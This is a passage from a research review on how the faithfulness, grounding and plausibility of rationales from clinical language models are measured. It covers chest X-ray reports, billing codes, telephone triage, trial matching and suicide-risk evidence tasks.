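A clinician may have no reason to object to the rationale in the top right cell, because the label is right and the sentence that justifies it is in the report. Someone deciding whether to accept the label can find that sentence in seconds, and knowing what happened inside the model wouldn't change the decision.

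*EviGen* (2026) has an LLM write rationales from selected parts of a patient's record and quote the record word for word for each observation. A program then checks that every quotation appears in the record. *EviGen* argues that a clinician can review such a rationale without reading the whole record. That slightly overstates the case, because a real quotation can still mislead if another note contradicts it. With a chest X-ray report, the reader can check the rest of the text for contradictions.

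*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for emergency department diagnosis, goes further and gives an LLM the correct diagnoses before it writes the rationales. The paper describes these rationales as post-hoc explanations that are still useful because they tie each diagnosis to a finding that a reader can check. *EarlyDx* requests rationales only for diagnoses that the evidence at least partly supports, a restriction that Wei and colleagues' merging model lacks.

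*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how clinical LLMs respond to altered cases, describes an explanation as faithful when the facts it cites support the model's answer. By that definition, the top right cell is faithful.

The best argument for also wanting the cause concerns the labels a model fails to assign. Suppose the model predicts edema from enlarged hearts. It will wrongly predict edema for a patient with an enlarged heart and clear lungs, but a reader who looks for the evidence will find none and can reject the label. If a patient has edema and a normal heart, the model will miss the edema. There will be no label to check and probably no rationale, so even perfect justifications won't reveal the mistake. A developer could have discovered the shortcut in advance by testing the model with sentences deleted.

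A grounded justification is therefore enough for a clinician checking a particular label, but whoever decides whether to deploy the model should want the causal test. Asking the model can't establish whether the stated reason produced the answer, since Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that asking an LLM to explain itself doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Running the tests on reports

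Nearly all the results above come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can use medical knowledge, eliminate options or remember the question from its training data. *CheXthought* (2026) is one exception, but it tested models on images instead of reports, withholding, partly hiding or blurring 300 chest X-rays. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) is another, covering billing codes assigned to patient notes, but it tested the faithfulness of words selected by attention weights instead of written explanations.

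Intervention tests should be easier to interpret for label extraction than for exams. When Xu and colleagues edited a question, the right answer usually stayed defensible, so an unchanged answer proved little. If a researcher deletes the only mention of a chest tube from a report, "support devices" is no longer a correct label. The model should drop that label and keep the others, so an unchanged answer is wrong.

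*Reading the Mask* uses a similar test for rationales based on structured breast MRI records. The researchers change one field, regenerate the rationale, and check that it reflects the change and is otherwise the same. This shows whether the rationale follows the record. Learning about the cause of a label would also require checking whether the label changes.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs to be self-consistent, describes a way to choose the edits. The researcher changes the factor in the prompt that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. For an X-ray report, if the rationale attributes edema to the hazy lungs, the researcher deletes every mention of them, including in the closing summary. If the model still predicts edema because the heart is enlarged, the rationale was unfaithful.

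The 100 hand-annotated MIMIC-CXR reports have roughly two labels each, so testing every label would take about 200 edited reports. Generating five answers per report, as in the original study, would require about 1,000 outputs from a small model, plus repeated runs on the unedited reports to measure random variation. The researcher would have to test the five original rationales instead of the merged one.

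## Scoring support in other clinical and high-stakes classification

Researchers have run a deletion test on software that assigns billing codes to patient notes, a task similar to assigning diseases to chest X-ray reports, as Wei and colleagues' models do. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (preprint August 2025, conference March 2026) measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. The rationales that agreed best with human evidence came from LLMs that had no part in choosing the codes, so the study could not test whether those rationales were faithful.

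### Billing codes

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the texts are discharge summaries, which hospitals write when patients leave. The summaries average about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words), much longer than X-ray reports, and have about 16 codes each.

The study tested the faithfulness of three classifiers, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. Each gives every token an attention weight for every code, and the most heavily weighted tokens serve as the rationale. The researchers adapted ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but measured the drop in accuracy instead of the drop in the model's confidence in its own label. One of their accuracy measures is precision@8, the share of the model's eight highest-ranked codes that are correct. This measure can miss faithful rationales for wrong codes. Suppose six of the eight codes are correct, and we delete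 the words that led the model to the two wrong ones. Those two codes may drop out of the top eight, but precision can't fall as long as the six correct codes stay in. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using correct answers in a faithfulness test applies here.

PLM-ICD did best on sufficiency. With only 200 tokens, or 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on all codes. On comprehensiveness, deleting the rationale hurt LAAT the most. It hurt PLM-ICD less than LAAT and, on two older datasets, less than CAML. The researchers suggest that PLM-ICD's prior training on medical text helps it use the remaining information. Redundancy may also contribute, since a patient's diabetes can appear in the medical history, the drug list and the final diagnosis.

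To test plausibility, medical professionals marked the evidence for each code in 150 summaries. The study then calculated F1 between their phrases and the machine's, counting either whole phrases or single tokens. If an annotator marks "type 2 diabetes" and the machine marks "type 2 diabetes mellitus", the phrases don't match, so the whole-phrase F1 is 0. With each word as a token, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/3 and F1 is 0.86.

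| Source of the rationale | F1 for whole phrases | F1 for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6% | 30.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18.6% | 27.8% |
| Entity linking | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| LAAT attention | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| PLM-ICD attention | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| CAML attention | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Gemini and LLaMA received the correct code and had to find phrases that supported it, so they made no prediction for their rationales to be faithful to. The attention rationales came from the classifiers' own predictions, but they hardly resembled what the annotators marked.

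The length of the rationales explains part of that gap. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, while the attention rationales in the table contain 200. If that means 200 for each code, as the study's formulas imply, a rationale that included all 13 would have an F1 of only about 12%. With 50 tokens and only the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's token F1 was 8% to 10%. That is still poor, but the table understates attention's performance.

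Entity linking has a different problem, because the linked data and the discharge summaries use different coding schemes. In one summary, every mention of "fall" has a code for repeated falls in the linked data, but the hospital used a code for a fall on the same level from slipping or tripping. The highlighted word is good evidence, but the comparison counts it as evidence for the wrong code. The researchers therefore consider the entity-linking scores underestimates. The same could happen with X-ray reports if one annotator labels a hazy area as lung opacity and another labels it as consolidation.

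The reference evidence has gaps too. The annotators marked evidence for 2,223 codes, but the hospital's records have 2,422 codes for the same summaries, and the paper lists codes for which the annotators found no support. A coder may have relied on another document or made a mistake. This is a problem for any score like reasoning recall, because if a true label has no evidence in the text, a rationale can cover it only by making an unsupported claim.

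Agreement also varied greatly between codes. Without examples, Gemini's F1 for whole phrases was 62.5% for high cholesterol and related conditions, but 9.0% for long-term use of anticoagulants. High cholesterol often appears by name in a note, while long-term anticoagulant use may have to be inferred from a drug and how long the patient has taken it. Adding examples from five annotated summaries to the prompt helped with all five codes tested. For high blood pressure, F1 for tokens rose from 27.0% to 53.8%. Gemini may have found better evidence, or it may have learned how much text these annotators tended to mark, and F1 would rise in either case.

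The researchers also used Gemini's phrases to train a model that marks evidence and assigns a code to each marked phrase in one step. Because it can't predict a code without marking some text, its reasoning comprehensiveness would be 1 by design if we count a marked phrase as a mention. It matched the annotators' phrases better than Gemini did (26.5% against 18.2% on the common codes), but its macro-averaged F1 for the codes was 53.5%, compared with 61.1% for PLM-ICD. The chest X-ray models showed a similar trade-off, with LLaMA producing the most accurate labels but the least complete rationales.

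### Telephone triage

In Alberta, nurses on a telephone health line decide what kind of care a caller needs. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read the nurse's note, choose one of 12 recommendations, and write a rationale. The recommendations range from home care to going to an emergency department immediately.

They compared the rationales with reference texts using BERTScore and BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that two texts share. Some references came from nurses, but those used in the experiments on the whole dataset came from an LLM that had seen the note and the correct recommendation. A high score in those experiments means that the small model writes like the larger one, which is weaker evidence of plausibility than agreement with nurses.

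BERTScore and BLEU can also disagree. In a smaller experiment, the same method had a higher BERTScore with LLM-written references than with the nurses' own (91.0 versus 88.1), but a lower BLEU score (16.5 versus 26.6). The nurses' rationales follow a checklist, with entries such as "[1] Earache AND [2] MODERATE pain", and a model can reproduce the exact wording of a checklist more easily than free prose. A researcher who reported only one measure could make either kind of rationale look easier to learn, depending on the measure chosen.

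Hasan and colleagues also had an LLM judge, Qwen-3-8B, grade 2,000 triage rationales from 1 to 5 on three questions. These are the results for their largest model:

| Name of the score | What the judge compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the rationale and the predicted recommendation | 4.43 |
| Coverage | the rationale and the nurse's note | 4.80 |
| Overlap | the rationale and the reference rationale | 2.63 |

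The names are confusing because "coverage" measures grounding, or how much of the clinical information in the rationale also appears in the note. "Correctness" is the closest to reasoning comprehensiveness because it concerns the model's own prediction, but it is stricter because the rationale has to justify the recommendation. The judge gave overlap only 2.63 out of 5, although the same model's BERTScore was 92.3. All the trained models had BERTScores between 91.0 and 92.3 on the full triage data, so the high score is not very informative by itself.

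One of the paper's examples shows why a rationale should be compared with the predicted label. A baby has repeatedly gasped for air, and the correct recommendation is to go to the emergency department now. A baseline model recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours, but wrote that the gasping required "immediate evaluation". The reference rationale also calls for immediate evaluation, so comparing the two rationales would not reveal that the model's rationale contradicts its predicted label.

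Reason2Decide's training is supposed to prevent such contradictions. Models usually learn to explain correct labels, then have to explain their own predictions, which may be wrong. Hasan and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the correct label in the training prompt with the model's prediction, in up to 90% of cases. However, the model still had to reproduce the reference rationale, which argues for the correct label, so when its prediction was wrong, it was learning to write a rationale that contradicted that prediction.

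The large model still scored higher on correctness than two versions of an earlier method, which scored 4.13 and 4.19. It also predicted the recommendations somewhat better, which would raise its correctness score because a rationale for the correct label fits a correct prediction. Scoring right and wrong predictions separately would show whether the training did more than improve the predictions. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked the rationales.

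### Accurate quotations and wrong answers

Two other clinical studies had people check rationales against patients' records. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to find patients who had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the past year. These patients are more likely to carry drug-resistant bacteria, so hospitals want to screen them. For each of 2,084 notes (safety filters blocked three others), the model answered yes or no, gave its reasoning and quoted the relevant text.

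Reviewers checked the model's reasoning and quotations for 50 sampled notes, half of them from patients with a recent stay, and for all 67 notes where the model and the human reviewers disagreed in the analysed runs. They found no factual errors, and every quotation was accurate. In one case, the model assumed that an accident happened in a residential setting, which the note implied but didn't state. Finding no errors in 50 sampled notes is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

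The 67 disagreements are more interesting because they include the model's mistakes. In one note, a caregiver had found the patient confused in the morning, and the model concluded that the patient had probably been in a care facility. The quotation was accurate and the inference was reasonable, but the answer was wrong. At the first hospital group, the most common false positives were patients in independent housing for older people, which didn't count as long-term care. A grounding check would pass these rationales, because the mistake is about what the label means.

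At the second hospital, the researchers reread 44 notes on which the model and the reviewers had disagreed, and decided that the model had been right in 37 of them. They didn't reread the notes on which the two had agreed, so they would have missed any errors that the model and the reviewers shared.

Negative answers are also hard to verify. About 94% of the patients had no recorded stay, and the usual reason for answering "no" is that the note doesn't mention one, which no quotation can prove. The model sometimes found indirect evidence, as with a patient who had been eating alone at a restaurant, but a reviewer has to read the whole note to confirm a "no". Reasoning recall and reasoning comprehensiveness avoid this problem by counting only the labels that are present.

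The earlier Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, found even more clearly that a good rationale can accompany a wrong decision. GPT-4 decided whether diabetic patients met each of 13 criteria for joining a clinical trial. Two clinicians then rated 486 of its rationales by how accurately they matched the patient's record:

| GPT-4's decision | Rationale correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
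|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Incorrect | 67% | 8% | 25% |

Wornow and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark's answers were wrong in these cases or clinicians can legitimately disagree about them. Both are plausible, since the two experts who created the answers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.54, and GPT-4 did much better after the researchers rewrote the definitions of the criteria. But it could also be that the facts in a rationale were right and the conclusion didn't follow from them. The ratings measured agreement with the record, so they wouldn't necessarily penalise this.

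GPT-4 was wrong in about 8% of its decisions on this benchmark. If the percentages in the table hold for those decisions, the chance of error is roughly 42% when the rationale is incorrect, but falls only to roughly 6% when it is fully correct. Checking rationales against the record would therefore be a good way to find decisions that need a second look, but would do little to confirm the others.

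The clinicians also found errors that a simple search for quotations would miss. GPT-4 sometimes cited an old drug or test result when a later note had a newer one. The old value appears in the record but no longer describes the patient. Radiology reports that mention findings from an earlier scan create a milder version of this problem.

### Evidence for suicide risk

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that scored evidence for suicide risk ratings. Fifteen teams used LLMs on posts from a Reddit forum. Experts had already rated each user's risk as low, moderate or severe. The systems received this rating and had to highlight the phrases that supported it, then summarise the evidence. They were explaining a label they had not chosen, as Gemini was with the billing codes, so the competition didn't test faithfulness.

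Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference phrases for 125 users. If E is the set of their phrases and H the set highlighted by the system, then:

recall = average, over the phrases in E, of the best BERTScore match in H

precision = average, over the phrases in H, of the best BERTScore match in E

This gives partial credit for a phrase that is close to the reference, unlike the strict matching in the billing-code study. But a system could get high recall by highlighting entire posts, so Chim and colleagues also report a weighted recall. If the system highlights more text than the annotators did, they multiply recall by the length of the reference text divided by the length of the system's highlighted text. With 20 reference tokens and 80 highlighted by the system, a recall of 0.90 becomes 0.225.

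*Archetypes and Entropy* describes an entry that reached an unweighted recall of 0.906. It compared the posts with typical statements of suicide risk and looked for sentences that were unusual, according to a language model, in a way that suggested risk. The two methods performed about equally well alone, and combining them improved performance significantly.

Highlighting real text doesn't guarantee that the text is relevant. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (2024) reports that its model once gave "This subreddit is a fantastic place" as evidence of risk. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) describes a system whose evidence is always exact text from the post, which prevents invented quotations but wouldn't prevent irrelevant ones like the subreddit sentence.

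The score for summaries has a different weakness, because averaging can hide a serious contradiction. Another language model estimates the probability that each sentence in the system's summary contradicts each sentence in the annotators' summary, and "consistency" is 1 minus the average over all pairs. If one sentence in a five-sentence summary flatly contradicts one of four reference sentences, and there are no other conflicts, only 1 of 20 pairs is bad and consistency is 0.95. A second score averages the highest contradiction probability for each sentence in the system's summary, which gives 0.20 in this example. Neither score penalizes omissions, so a bland summary that leaves out the most serious evidence could do very well on both.

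The next year's competition replaced risk levels with adaptive and maladaptive "self-states", meaning patterns of feeling, thought and behaviour that help or harm a person. Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025) kept recall as the main score for evidence in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* because they considered missing important evidence worse than including too much. Their annotators had also marked only the most salient phrase for each element of a self-state, so a precision score could penalise other valid phrases. *MedCaseReasoning* left out precision for a similar reason.

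Tseriotou and colleagues added a check on whether the highlighted phrases support the summary. For each phrase, they take the highest probability that it implies any one sentence in the summary, then average these probabilities over the phrases. This measures how much of the highlighted evidence the summary covers. If a system highlights two phrases and writes five sentences, two that follow from the phrases and three that it invented, the score could still be 1. To measure grounding, they would have to average over the summary's sentences instead.

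### Has anyone adopted the two scores?

A search of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no later study that uses reasoning recall and reasoning comprehensiveness as Wei and colleagues define them. The search may have missed papers, and Wei and colleagues' study was only about five months old. Zhao and colleagues' scores for chest X-ray reasoning are closely related, but they have different names and treat denied diseases differently.

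*UR²-MLLM* (2026), which trains models to write radiology reports from images, had GPT-4o rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clinical plausibility, faithfulness and coherence. On 50 samples per model, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 2.38 for faithfulness and the version with GRPO scored 2.26, but the overall averages of the three models tested were within 0.07 of each other. The paper partly attributes one model's lead in coherence to its longer outputs, since LLM judges tend to favour length. These ratings are harder to interpret than Wei and colleagues' scores, because a reader can list the diseases that a rationale left out but can't tell from a rating what is missing.

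The two scores would also be of little use for some of the tasks above. A triage note or a trial criterion has only one label, so comprehensiveness for a single rationale would be 0 or 1, and most rationales would presumably mention the label they explain. Billing codes are a better fit, because a summary has many of them and a rationale can easily omit some. The system in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* is also a better fit, because it covers 24 risk and protective factors. It uses a separate yes-or-no question for each factor, partly because models that generate a list can leave out plausible labels. The same tendency might help explain why the untuned chest X-ray models mentioned more true diseases in their rationales than in their answers.

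The table sorts the cases by the property that each study measured. A dash means that the study reported no measure of it.

| Task | Coverage | Grounding | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray labels | reasoning recall and comprehensiveness | two radiologists' choice of the more accurate rationale in 50 pairs | – | – |
| Billing codes | – | – | F1 for tokens against annotators' evidence: 30% for Gemini, 3–5% for attention | deletion tests, for attention only |
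| Telephone triage | fit with the predicted label: 4.43 out of 5 | fit with the note: 4.80 out of 5 | similarity to reference rationales: 2.63 out of 5 | – |
| Care-facility residence | – | no factual errors in 117 notes | – | – |
| Trial eligibility | – | fully correct for 89% of right decisions and 67% of wrong ones | – | – |
| Suicide risk (2024) | – | – | recall of annotators' phrases: 0.906 for one entry | – |
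| Self-states (2025) | share of highlighted phrases reflected in the summary | – | recall of annotators' phrases | – |
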